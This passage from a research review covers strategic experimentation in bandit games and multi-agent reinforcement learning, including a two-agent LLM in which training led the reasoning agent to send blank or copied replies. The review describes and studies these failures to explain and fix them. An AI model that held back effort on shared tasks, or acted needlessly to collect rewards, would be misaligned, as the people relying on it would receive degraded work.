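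Agents that each maximise their own payoff give up before the cooperative stopping point. Suppose three of them have reached p = 20%. An agent that tries for another second loses 5 points. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,800 = 3.6 points for that agent and 10.8 for the three together. The group should continue, but each agent would expect to lose by being the one that tries. Keller and colleagues show that when the agents all follow the same strategy, they give up at 23.3%, exactly as a lone agent would, and together do no more testing than one agent, however many of them there are.

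They also experiment more slowly. When their belief is somewhat higher, each agent would try the risky option if it were alone, but prefers to let the others do some of the experimenting. As p approaches 23.3%, the agents spend so little time on the risky option that they never quite reach the stopping point.

Taking turns helps. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which one agent tries the option while the others wait, and then they swap. The more evenly the agents share the trials, the faster they learn. If they swap infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, they can do nearly the efficient amount of testing, though they still do it too slowly. This works because no agent ever has a final turn, and each keeps testing to get the next agent to take over.

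According to *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), agents do less testing of their own when more free background information is available from outside the group.

Differences between the agents can determine who does the testing. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) gave two players different safe options and found that, if the difference is large enough, each player stops testing at a fixed belief about the risky option, and the one with the better safe option tests less. They suggest this is why new technologies often come from startups instead of established firms. In this case, the agent with the least to lose goes first, and it may not be the best informed. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) considers players who differ instead in how well they can explore the risky option. It found that every equilibrium of the type Keller and colleagues studied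 has the same total amount of testing, but some resolve the uncertainty faster.

### Trying in order to encourage others

Having colleagues can also make an agent more willing to try. Bolton and Harris identified the *encouragement effect*, in which an agent keeps trying beyond the point where it would stop alone, because good results may persuade the others to resume. According to Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), the agent's attempt must make later attempts by others more likely, and those later attempts must be valuable to the agent, for this effect to occur.

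The health authorities' drug trial fails the second condition. One cure proves that the drug works, so the authority that achieved it has nothing left to learn from the others. If a cure were only encouraging evidence, that authority could still learn from later trials.

Keeping results private can also encourage agents to experiment. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, studied agents that see what their colleagues try but not whether it works. In total, these agents test at least as much as they would if results were public, and they can test more than is best for the group. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), explains that an agent may continue after failures so that another agent will think the first has succeeded and start trying too. The first agent can then learn from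 the other's trials. Publicly announcing penalties for failure would prevent this by revealing that the attempt had failed.

### When the news is a failure

In the drug example, an agent whose trial fails loses only the safe pay it gave up. An agent facing a failure penalty is closer to the situation in *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015), where information arrives through harmful accidents. In the paper's example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

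In the simplest version of the model, a good new machine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down at random and costs its user h each time. The old machine has a known running cost. A single breakdown proves that the new machine is bad, and everyone abandons it. Each day without a breakdown makes everyone more optimistic about it.

In Keller and Rady's numerical example, the old machine costs 2 per period, and a bad new machine breaks down once per period on average, at a cost of 8 each time. Someone who considered only immediate costs would try the new machine if its chance of being bad were at most 25%. A lone agent that also values what it learns would accept up to 40%, and a cooperating pair would accept up to 50%. Two separate agents that follow the same strategy would accept up to about 46%, but above 33% each would use the new machine only part of the time.

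Unlike the agents in the drug example, each of these two is more willing to try the machine than it would be alone. A period without a breakdown is encouraging but not conclusive, so an agent that tries the machine can lead its colleague to try it too, and then learn from the colleague's results. Both are still less willing to try it than a cooperating pair would be.

An agent may not benefit from letting the other go first. In one of Keller and Rady's equilibria, one agent tries the machine while the outlook is poor, and the other takes over if nothing breaks. The second agent ends up worse off than the first because it has to do the next stage of testing itself.

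An extra penalty can undo the encouragement. Suppose the agents' employer adds a fine of 4 to every breakdown and keeps the money, so the organisation as a whole loses nothing from the fine. By Keller and Rady's formulas, the two agents, acting separately, would then try the new machine only if its chance of being bad were below about 34%, though trying it would still be worthwhile for the organisation at up to 50%.

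These results come from quite special cases. Horner and Skrzypacz note in their survey of the field that theorists have solved such games only for a limited set of random processes, with two possible states of the world.

### Free-riding in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein tested the drug-trial version of the model, in which a success is conclusive, on 100 people in Sydney. Participants played in groups of two or three, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each group played six games lasting 32 to 230 seconds, and players could switch between the safe and risky options at any time. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member. In the other half, its quality was independent for each member, so players could see a colleague's results but couldn't learn from them. Any difference between the two halves must come from the chance to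 learn from others.

| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, independent quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the risky option | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where free-riding can pay | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player trying it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
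| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The measures of time exclude the period after a success had settled the matter. Even so, the first row doesn't prove that people were free-riding, because a group that shares its bad news should become pessimistic sooner. The second row therefore compares players at the same range of beliefs, from 23% to about 34% for pairs. A lone player should keep trying throughout that range, but players who could learn from others kept trying only half the time.

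They also did better overall, despite the free-riding. The benefit of shared information outweighed the loss from fewer trials, although the difference in payoffs for pairs was only marginally significant. Eye-tracking showed that players looked at their partners' results much more when those results were informative.

Contrary to the theory, the players held back even at high beliefs, where each player does best by trying no matter what the others do. In that range, pairs with a shared option tried it 68% of the time, compared with 90% for pairs with independent options. The players also continued too long. In the longest game, pairs with a shared option still tried it 51% of the time after the belief had fallen below 23%, when they should have stopped altogether.

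If players can take into account the whole history of the game, and not just the current belief, their best equilibrium is for everyone to try the risky option until p falls to 23.3% and then stop. This is simple and pays more than the turn-taking equilibria, but the players didn't settle on it. They switched back and forth and often left one person trying alone. Hoelzemann and Klein think that taking turns may have appealed to the players, but don't regard this as proven.

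They knew of only one earlier experiment on strategic experimentation in groups, by Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016). In it, two players played for two periods, and both knew who had less to lose by going first. Neither experiment tests what happens when failure itself is penalised. In the Sydney games, a player who tried the risky option without success gave up 10 points a second but never lost points already earned.

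## How learning agents stop attempting an action that was punished

An agent that has learned to stay silent isn't waiting for a colleague to take the risk, as agents in a waiting contest are. It may not even have been trained with any information that it has colleagues. An agent can learn to stay silent even when the whole team shares every penalty, so that nobody gains by leaving the risk to somebody else.

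### Two games with a safe action

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had two agents play simple games over and over. In each round, both agents choose one of three actions at the same moment, and both receive the same reward. In the *climbing game*, agent A picks a column and agent B picks a row:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
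|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| A's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The averages assume that the other agent chooses at random, roughly as it does at the start of training. The best combination, a0 with b0, gives a reward of 11, but a0 averages −6.3 because B chooses b0 only a third of the time. Action a2 never brings a loss and averages 3.7, so A learns to prefer it. B learns to prefer b2 in the same way.

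In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents therefore began by playing a2 with b2, for 5 points. B eventually switched to b1 to get 6 while A kept choosing a2. A then switched to a1 for 7 points, and they stayed there. To reach 11, they would both have to switch in the same round, and if only one switched, both would lose 30.

In the failure researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*, agents prefer a safe action because the better joint action brings a penalty whenever a partner doesn't match it.

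Claus and Boutilier vary the size of that penalty, k, in their *penalty game*. The agents earn 10 points if both choose their first action or both choose their third, but receive the penalty k if one chooses the first and the other the third. The middle action is safe and earns 2 points if both choose it. Every other combination earns nothing. With a partner who chooses at random, a risky action averages (10 + k)/3 points and the safe one averages 2/3, so the risky actions look worse once k is below −8. At k = −100 they average −30, and according to Claus and Boutilier the agents are then virtually certain to settle on the safe action.

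Some of these agents could see each other's moves and learned the value of every combination, so they had all the information they needed to find the 10s. This made little difference because they still judged each action by what it would earn if the partner kept behaving as it had.

In larger teams, the safe action looks even better compared with the risky ones. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the penalty game to n agents, who earn n points if they all choose the same risky action, n/2 if they all choose the safe one, and −n if they mix the two risky actions and nobody plays safe. When teammates choose at random, a risky action in a two-agent game earns an average of 0 points and the safe one earns 0.33. With five agents, the averages are −0.86 and 0.03.

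### Eight hunters that stop hunting

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, tested the problem in a longer task. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Each agent sees only the 5×5 area around itself. At each step, it can move in one of four directions, stay still, or try to catch an adjacent prey. If two agents next to a prey both try to catch it, the team earns 10 points, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. The team can therefore make at most four captures, for 40 points. If an agent tries alone, the team receives a penalty. A game ends when all the hunters have left or after 200 steps.

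Three of the training methods in the comparison score each agent's actions separately. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns on its own and treats the others as part of its environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents together and estimate the team's score as the sum of the agents' scores. QMIX combines the scores more flexibly, but raising one agent's score can never lower the team's score.

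Without a penalty, VDN did as well as the method Böhmer and colleagues proposed. As the penalty grew, VDN's results varied more across the eight training runs, and it failed completely at penalties of −1.5 or harsher. At −2, VDN, QMIX and IQL all scored 0 points.

These teams scored exactly 0 because they had stopped trying to catch anything. If they had kept trying and failing, their scores would have been negative.

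The cause is that a sum of separate scores can't express the fact that catching is worth 10 with a partner and −2 without one. It gives each agent's attempt a single score, which depends on how often the other agents happened to join in. Dam (2022), in *Deep Maximum Q-Learning*, works this out for two hunters who are already next to the same prey. If the partner picks one of its six actions at random, an attempt at a penalty of −2 is worth

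(1/6) × 10 − (5/6) × 2 = 0.

Any other action is worth −0.33, because the partner will sometimes try to catch alone, which brings the team a penalty. Catching is still slightly better, but it becomes the worse choice once the partner tries to catch less than one time in seven.

Training normally shifts from random exploration towards the action with the highest estimate, so a small early preference grows. The table continues Dam's example, with an exploring partner that picks at random from all six actions.

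| Partner's behaviour | Chance that it tries to catch | Value of catching | Value of any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 16.7% | 0 | −0.33 |
| Prefers another action, explores 50% of the time | 8.3% | −1.0 | −0.17 |
| Prefers another action, explores 5% of the time | 0.8% | −1.9 | −0.02 |
| Prefers catching, explores 5% of the time | 95.8% | 9.5 | −1.9 |

Hunters learn to attempt captures if their partners are willing to join them and become reluctant otherwise, so either habit reinforces itself. A few lucky joint captures early on could therefore decide the result, which would explain why VDN's runs differed so much at moderate penalties.

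By this arithmetic, a hunter with a random partner should prefer catching until the penalty reaches −2.5, but VDN already failed at −1.5. The example is probably too favourable to catching, because hunters in the full game often have no partner within reach of the same prey.

A task that needs more partners is harder still. In *UneVEn* (2020), three hunters had to act together to make a capture. If each has six actions and chooses at random, the chance that two partners both join is 1 in 36. QMIX and VDN learned this task without a penalty but failed at the three highest of the four penalties tested. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a similar hunting task, describes a typical failure in which all agents crowd into a corner of the grid.

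### Why the hunters don't start again

Learning agents usually keep exploring a little, but this is unlikely to correct a bad estimate of the catch action, because a hunter that tries to catch at random will nearly always do so alone. If both hunters prefer another action and explore 5% of the time, each tries to catch once in 120 decisions, and they try together once in 14,400. For each joint capture there are 238 solo attempts, so the team gains 10 points from the capture and loses 476 from the solo attempts.

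The hunters' low estimates are therefore accurate. Each hunter is right not to try, given how its partner behaves, and however many attempts it makes, it cannot learn from them that both should change. Claus and Boutilier reached a similar conclusion about their games. Agents leave an established combination of actions only after many exploratory moves close together, and the chance of this vanishes as exploration declines. Once exploration stops, agents no longer get even misleading evidence, because an action that nobody tries produces no results.

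Removing the penalty at this point would help very slowly. With a partner that tries to catch once in 120 decisions, an attempt without a penalty is worth 0.08 points. The hunter's old estimate of −1.9 would rise towards that figure only when the hunter happened to try catching again.

The server agent that gave up after two unlucky failures can recover more easily, because it doesn't depend on a partner to do so. When it occasionally tries again at random, it will usually succeed, so it stays silent for good only if exploration ends too early.

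### A robot that stands still

A single agent's avoidance of a punished action can be temporary. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross a course with obstacles. It received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Moving at random made it fall far more often than walk, so it learned early on to stand still.

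MacGlashan and colleagues could see this because their method keeps a separate estimate for each part of the reward. Early in training, the robot's choices depended mostly on the penalty it expected for falling. Its estimate of the reward for moving forward was close to zero because it hardly moved.

They then gave the falling penalty a weight of 0.01 at the start of training and gradually raised it to 1. The robot still estimated the full penalty for a fall from the beginning, and the weight determined only how much that estimate affected its choice of actions. Over ten trials, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training updates than robots with a constant penalty. However, the robots with a constant penalty also learned to walk eventually, so the schedule only saved time.

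The hunters might gain more from a gradual penalty, because they don't recover on their own. A pair that has already learned to catch together has little reason to stop when the penalty starts. With a partner that tries 95.8% of the time, an attempt is worth 9.5 points at a penalty of −2 and still 9.4 at −5.

The drawback is that agents fail more often while the penalty is low. These failures hardly matter in a simulation, but on a live server they would do real damage. If one of the available repairs usually wipes the backups, for example, the designer wants agents to avoid it from the start.

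### Scoring actions together

A more direct remedy is to estimate the value of joint actions, so that "both catch" has its own score. Eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million combinations, far too many to try. Böhmer and colleagues' deep coordination graphs (DCG) instead score the actions of two agents at a time, which means 28 pairs with 36 action combinations each. One neural network learns the scores for all the pairs, so each pair's experience also helps the others. Before acting, the agents exchange messages to find the combination with the highest total score.

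When DCG connected every agent to every other, it solved the hunting task at a penalty of −2 in every run. When it connected the agents only in a ring, a line or a star, some runs came close to the best possible score and others returned 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures were made by unconnected agents. The network would then have had no joint score to credit for those captures, and the agents would have stopped trying before the connected pairs could learn that catching together was rewarded.

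QTRAN, an older method that scores the whole team's actions together, also learned the task but needed more training data. Giving one controller all the information isn't enough either. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a central network that received every agent's observations failed to learn to hunt properly once there was a penalty. The paper attributes this partly to the large amount of input the network had to handle.

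Joint scores work best when the agents can also choose together. Claus and Boutilier's agents knew the value of every combination of actions and still settled for 2 points, because each chose separately and assumed that its partner wouldn't change. A team whose members can't communicate while they work may have the same problem.

### Forgiving early failures

Agents that have to act separately can instead give less weight to bad results. Dam traces this approach to *distributed Q-learning*, a method from 2000 in which each agent assumes that its partners will do whatever has worked best so far. In effect, it remembers only the best result of each action. *Hysteretic learning* is less extreme, because the agent still learns from bad results, but more slowly than from good ones. In *lenient learning*, the agent ignores low rewards early in training, on the assumption that its partners are still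 exploring, and gradually ignores fewer of them.

Suppose a hysteretic agent moves its estimate 10% of the way towards a better-than-expected result, but only 1% of the way towards a worse one. With a random partner and a penalty of −2, its estimate for catching settles at around 6 points instead of 0, while its estimates for other actions stay near 0. Both hunters therefore keep trying to catch, and as they do so more often, the optimistic estimate becomes accurate.

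The same rule can make an agent persist with a bad action. For example, suppose a server repair works only 10% of the time. Each of the five agents earns 10 points when it succeeds, and the proposer loses 9 when it fails. On average, the proposer loses 7.1 points and the group as a whole loses 3.1. A hysteretic agent with the learning rates above would estimate the value of proposing the repair at about +1, and would keep proposing it. An agent that sees only its own action and the reward can't tell whether a proposal failed because the repair was bad, as here, or because a partner was absent. Forgiving failures therefore protects the agent from learning to stay silent, but also leads it to make some proposals it should have withheld.

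Dam found a case of this in the hunting game. When two prey are within reach, the environment assigns each hunter one at random, so two hunters who both try may still go after different prey. An agent that remembers its best result will expect the full reward every time.

Lenient learning reduces this danger by becoming stricter as training goes on, since a truly bad action will keep failing after the partners' behaviour has settled. The designer has to decide how quickly the leniency should fade. Dam reports that critics find lenient methods complicated to implement, hard to tune and slow to learn. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have mostly added optimism through ad hoc adjustments, with no mathematical account of what it does, and proposes understanding it as a form of risk-seeking.

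### Being optimistic only when exploring

An agent can also keep realistic estimates and use optimism only to decide what to try next. Claus and Boutilier tested early versions of this idea in the penalty game with k = −10, where ordinary agents sometimes ended up with 10 points and sometimes with 2. Agents that judged each action by its best possible result did badly, because two combinations of actions give 10 points and the agents couldn't settle on one. When the agents also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action, they reached 10 points every time. Claus and Boutilier described these experiments as preliminary.

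In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks. In one of their tests, two agents earn 8 points if both choose the first of three actions, lose 12 if only one does, and otherwise get 0. QMIX estimated the value of the best combination at −7.76 points instead of 8, partly because it can't represent such payoffs exactly. Zhang and colleagues add that training weights each combination by how often the agents try it while exploring, so errors on rarely tried combinations have little effect.

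The method trains a second set of networks that raises its estimates after good results and barely lowers them after bad ones. The agents use these networks only to choose exploratory actions, which makes them try the promising combination more often. With this change, QMIX estimated the best combination at 7.8.

Random rewards could still mislead the second set of networks, since the luckiest result of a bad action may be better than the usual result of a good one. But the agents would waste some exploration on the bad action without necessarily adopting it, because their main estimates still include the failures. The method is therefore a safer use of optimism than hysteretic learning, if the extra failed attempts are acceptable.

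### The problem in 2026

With many newer methods, agents still stop attempting penalised actions. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight hunters in a similar task with penalties of 0, −2 and −5. Every method did well without a penalty. As the penalty increased, hunters trained with the existing methods learned to avoid catching and scored about 0. These methods included several designed to overcome the limits of VDN and QMIX. Of these, WQMIX, which puts less weight on errors about inferior combinations, coped only with moderate penalties, and ResQ gave unstable results.

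Tao and colleagues explain these failures with *stable points*, combinations of actions that training keeps returning to once the agents prefer them. Training succeeds reliably only if the best combination is strongly stable and no other combination is stable. They show that WQMIX can move away from the best combination even after finding it, while another method, QPLEX, can get stuck at any of several inferior ones.

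Their own method, multi-round value factorization (MRVF), doesn't try to find the best combination in one go. It finds a reasonably good one and then looks only for improvements on it. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has the following payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 5 |

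Action 1 averages −5.3 and action 3 averages −2.3 when the partner chooses at random, so agents that learn separately tend to settle on action 3 and earn 5 points. MRVF then subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces any negative result with 0. This leaves only one nonzero payoff, a 3 for the combination that was originally worth 8. Action 1 now averages 1 and the other actions average 0, so the agents switch to action 1.

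MRVF treats a failed attempt as no worse than carrying on as before, but only while the agents are searching for something better. It keeps a separate estimate of the true payoffs, including penalties, and checks each candidate against it before adopting it, so an action that is actually bad should fail the check. If the estimate is accurate, this separates learned silence from justified abstention better than a general tolerance of bad results does.

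MRVF had the best results in the hunting task at every penalty, including −5. Tao and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

The problem also depends heavily on the task. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that a widely used set of StarCraft II battles probably doesn't cause relative overgeneralisation, and QMIX does well on it. Tao and colleagues point out that in those battles, one agent's choice at a single step has little effect on the result. A lone attempt does little harm, so the agents don't learn to avoid it.

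Even MRVF needs the agents to find the good combination by chance occasionally. Tao and colleagues tested this with randomly generated one-round games in which the agents earn a reward only if they all agree, and any deviation brings a large penalty. With three agents and five actions, one combination in 25 earns a reward, and MRVF always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions, only one in 4,096 earns a reward. MRVF still did better than the other methods, but the rewards were too rare for it to learn from reliably.

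## The lazy-agent problem in teams trained on a shared reward

The hunters in the previous section stopped trying to catch prey because the team lost points whenever one of them tried alone. Even when no action carries a penalty, an agent that shares a reward can learn to contribute little because a teammate is already doing the job well. Such an agent is called a *lazy agent*.

### The footballer who stops shooting

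*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in pairs of agents trained on simple maze games. Each agent saw only a small area around itself, and both received the same reward. When a single learning algorithm received both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions, one agent did all the useful work and the other stayed idle, even though this arrangement should make coordination easy. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from acting.

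They compare this to a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player happens to become the better scorer, the weaker player gets worse results on average when it shoots, so it learns not to shoot.

If the better player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker one from 10%, for example, a pass to the better player is worth 0.3 goals and a shot by the weaker one 0.1. No rule penalises a missed shot, but the team's reward is 0.2 goals lower on average when the weaker player shoots instead of passing, which has the same effect in training as a penalty of 0.2 for shooting.

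Passing is the right choice for the weaker player in the short term, but a player that never shoots never improves, so the team ends up with one good scorer when it might have had two. In relative overgeneralisation, by contrast, the abandoned action would raise the team's reward immediately if the partner joined in.

The weaker player isn't free-riding strategically either. Both players receive the same reward and shooting has no personal downside, so neither gains by leaving the risk to the other. The usual test for strategic silence, lowering the failure penalty, can't be used here because there is no such penalty.

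### Splitting the team's value

A designer could reward each player separately, but as Sunehag and colleagues point out, it is hard to write individual rewards that still lead to the best result for the team. Their method, VDN, which appeared in the hunting experiments, learns how to divide the credit. Each agent i has a neural network that takes the agent's own observations so far, hᵢ, and a possible action, aᵢ, and produces a score Qᵢ. The algorithm estimates the team's value as the sum of these scores:

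Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d)

After each step, it compares this sum with the team's reward plus the value it expects from then on, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. No agent gets its own reward, but each network receives only its own agent's observations, so it tends to learn the part of the team's reward that those observations predict. If one agent usually collects eight apples in its part of a maze and the other collects two, the networks can learn roughly those values from a shared reward of ten.

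After training, each agent picks the action it scores highest. Because the team's total score is the sum of the agents' scores, these separate choices also give the highest total, so the agents don't need a central controller to choose their actions.

In Sunehag and colleagues' tests, VDN did much better than either the central learner or independently trained agents. It did best with some additions, including sharing one set of network weights among all the agents. Anything one agent learns is then available to the other, so neither can become permanently idle. However, some jobs need specialised roles, which require each agent to receive a label as part of its input. The same network can then learn to be active under one label and idle under another.

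VDN works best when the agents' contributions add up, as in collecting apples. Football has only one ball, so a shot by the weaker player replaces a shot by the better one. A sum of separate scores can't accurately represent this or the hunters' need for a partner.

### When one repair is enough

It also can't represent a job that needs only one agent. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which two machines have failed and each agent can repair one or wait. The system needs both machines in one version of the game, but in the other either machine is enough, so the second repair is wasted.

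Suppose a repair lowers the team's reward by 2 points and a system failure lowers it by 20. The table shows the team's reward for each choice one agent can make.

| | Other agent waits | Other agent repairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both machines needed: wait | −20 | −22 | −21 |
| Both machines needed: repair | −22 | −4 | −13 |
| One machine enough: wait | −20 | −2 | −11 |
| One machine enough: repair | −2 | −4 | −3 |

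If the agents try all four combinations equally often, VDN scores repairing 8 points above waiting in both versions. Bhustali and colleagues prove that the difference is half the cost of failure, minus the cost of the repair, whether or not the second machine is needed. Both agents therefore repair, which is right when both machines are needed but wastes 2 points when one is enough.

QMIX has the same problem. It never lets a higher score for one agent lower the team's score, so it can't represent a repair that is valuable when the other agent waits but wasteful when both repair.

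The proof assumes that the penalty for failure is far larger than for a repair. If a repair deducts 12 points instead of 2, the same formula gives 20/2 − 12 = −2, so both agents prefer to wait. The system then fails, for a loss of 20 points, when one repair would have limited the loss to 12. The method can produce too much initiative or none, depending on the penalties.

In the opening example, one working repair is enough to fix the server. Decentralised training methods also did worse with this kind of redundancy in a longer task designed by Bhustali and colleagues, in which four agents each inspect and repair one deteriorating component. When the system needed all four components, the methods came within 0.3% of a near-optimal central plan on average. When any one component was enough, the average gap was 10.3%. The best VDN policy cost about 15% more than the central plan, and the best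 QMIX policy cost 12.5% more.

The extra cost came from repairing too much in some runs, and from timing inspections badly or letting the risk of failure rise in others, not from laziness. An idle agent isn't necessarily lazy. The central plan itself left two of the four agents idle, maintaining the two components that were cheapest to repair and letting the other two fail. A training method that made every agent contribute would have done worse here.

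### Comparing an action with its absence

Another way to assign credit is to estimate how much the team's reward would change if one agent had acted differently. A *difference reward*, an idea Sunehag and colleagues trace to work by Tumer and Wolpert, does this directly:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here G is the team's reward, a is the set of actions the agents took, and a₋ᵢ is the same set without agent i's action. The default action cᵢ, often doing nothing, replaces agent i's action.

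The main benefit of a difference reward is less noise. Suppose 100 agents each have a separate job with a 50% chance of earning the team 10 points. An agent trained on the shared reward has to detect the 10 points from its own success among random variation of about 50 points from the other 99 jobs. Its difference reward is 10 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't.

To calculate this, the designer needs to know what the team would have earned without the agent, which is why Sunehag and colleagues say difference rewards can be impractical. The designer can replay a simulated situation with one action changed, but can't replay a live server failure.

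A *counterfactual baseline* replaces the replay with a learned estimate. The method, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a central network to estimate the value Q of any combination of actions. It then compares the agent's action with the average of what that agent might have done, while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

In this formula, s is the situation, and πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the agent's current probability of choosing the alternative a′ᵢ. Suppose the weaker footballer passes 80% of the time and shoots 20%. The average value of the player's choices is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26 goals. A pass receives +0.04 and a shot receives −0.16, so the player still learns to stop shooting.

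The difference reward has the same result, because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action and so can't change which action looks best. Both methods give the agent a clearer measure of its effect on the team, but the weaker player's shots do lower the team's reward until that player has had more practice. The counterfactual baseline's estimates are also likely to be least reliable for actions that a lazy agent rarely takes.

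Neither method removes the incentive for strategic silence. If two agents propose repairs that both work, each has a difference reward of zero, because the server would have recovered with the other's repair alone. An agent that expects another agent to succeed therefore has little to gain from proposing, and any personal penalty for failure still applies.

### Rewarding agents for having an effect

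*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAIES, a method that rewards activity itself. It is meant for tasks with sparse rewards, where a team may act for a long time before receiving any reward. LAIES defines laziness by an agent's causal effect on *external states*, the parts of the environment outside the agents, which in football would include the position of the ball.

The definition uses *do-calculus*, a mathematical method for working out what happens when someone sets a variable to a particular value. This matters because an agent may often be near the ball when it moves without being what moved it. A fully lazy agent has no effect on the external state. One way to write this is

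P(e′ | do(a)) = P(e′ | do(b)) for any two actions a and b,

where e′ is the next external state. The equation means that changing the agent's action wouldn't change what happens next.

LAIES trains a model to predict how external states change, then uses it to estimate what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Agents receive one extra reward for their individual effect on these states and another for their effect as a team. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several tasks, including Google Research Football and a sparse-reward version of the StarCraft battles.

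Unlike a difference reward, an extra reward for shooting can change which action looks best. The weaker footballer would start shooting if the extra reward were worth more than 0.2 goals. That might give it enough practice to become a good scorer, but it would also keep shooting if it never improved.

Rewarding agents for affecting their environment can encourage unnecessary actions. A server agent could earn a reward for diligence by restarting a healthy machine, but would earn nothing for correctly leaving it alone. The reward is therefore safest in a simulation where unnecessary actions do little harm, and a designer would probably want to reduce it once the agents had learned what works.

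### A language model that sends blank replies

Laziness in teams of language models can have a different cause. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* examines ReMA, a framework in which two agents solve maths problems by taking turns. A planning agent decides what to do next and checks progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both run on the same model with different instructions, and training rewards them only for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank replies or repeated what the planner had written, which left the planner to solve the problem.

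To measure an agent's influence, the researchers compared the model's predictions for a step with and without access to the text of the previous step. They calculated the difference as a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

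The paper traces this to how ReMA adjusts for the length of an exchange. The agents attempt each problem several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage* A, which is positive if it did better than the average of those attempts and negative if it did worse. Training makes the replies in attempts with positive advantages more likely. ReMA gives each turn a weight of A/T, where T is the number of turns, so that long exchanges don't count for more than short ones.

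Suppose two exchanges both reach the right answer and have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/6 in the long one, so a blank reply in the short exchange gets three times as much reinforcement as a useful reply in the long one. Early in training, exchanges with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so training favoured those replies.

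This is a flaw in the training objective. The explanation doesn't require the reasoning agent to fear making a mistake, and an agent that never risked a penalty could learn the same habit.

However, this explanation is incomplete. The paper claims that training also favours short exchanges when they fail, because it discourages them less. By its own formula, training should discourage them more. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the short exchange has a weight of −1/2, and each turn of the long one has a weight of −1/6. If short exchanges succeed at the same rate as the group as a whole, the encouragement and discouragement cancel out on average. Dividing by T should therefore favour lazy replies mainly when short exchanges do better than the group average, which is plausible for problems the planner can solve alone.

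### Making both agents contribute

The paper's own method, Dr. MAMR, no longer divides by the number of turns. It also gives each step credit of its own:

credit for a step = A + α × influence + β × restart reward

The constants α and β weight the two additions. During training, the method estimates a step's influence by removing it from the conversation and measuring how the probability of the next step changes. It averages the result over similar steps in other attempts so that the score depends less on exact wording.

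When both agents contribute more, conversations get longer, and the reasoning agent can get stuck on its own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR therefore lets it discard its earlier replies and begin again. The agent receives a restart reward of +1 if discarding them makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse.

The researchers tested the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and six other benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct answers with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters:

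| | MATH500 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| ReMA plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 | not reported |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5 | 55.1 |

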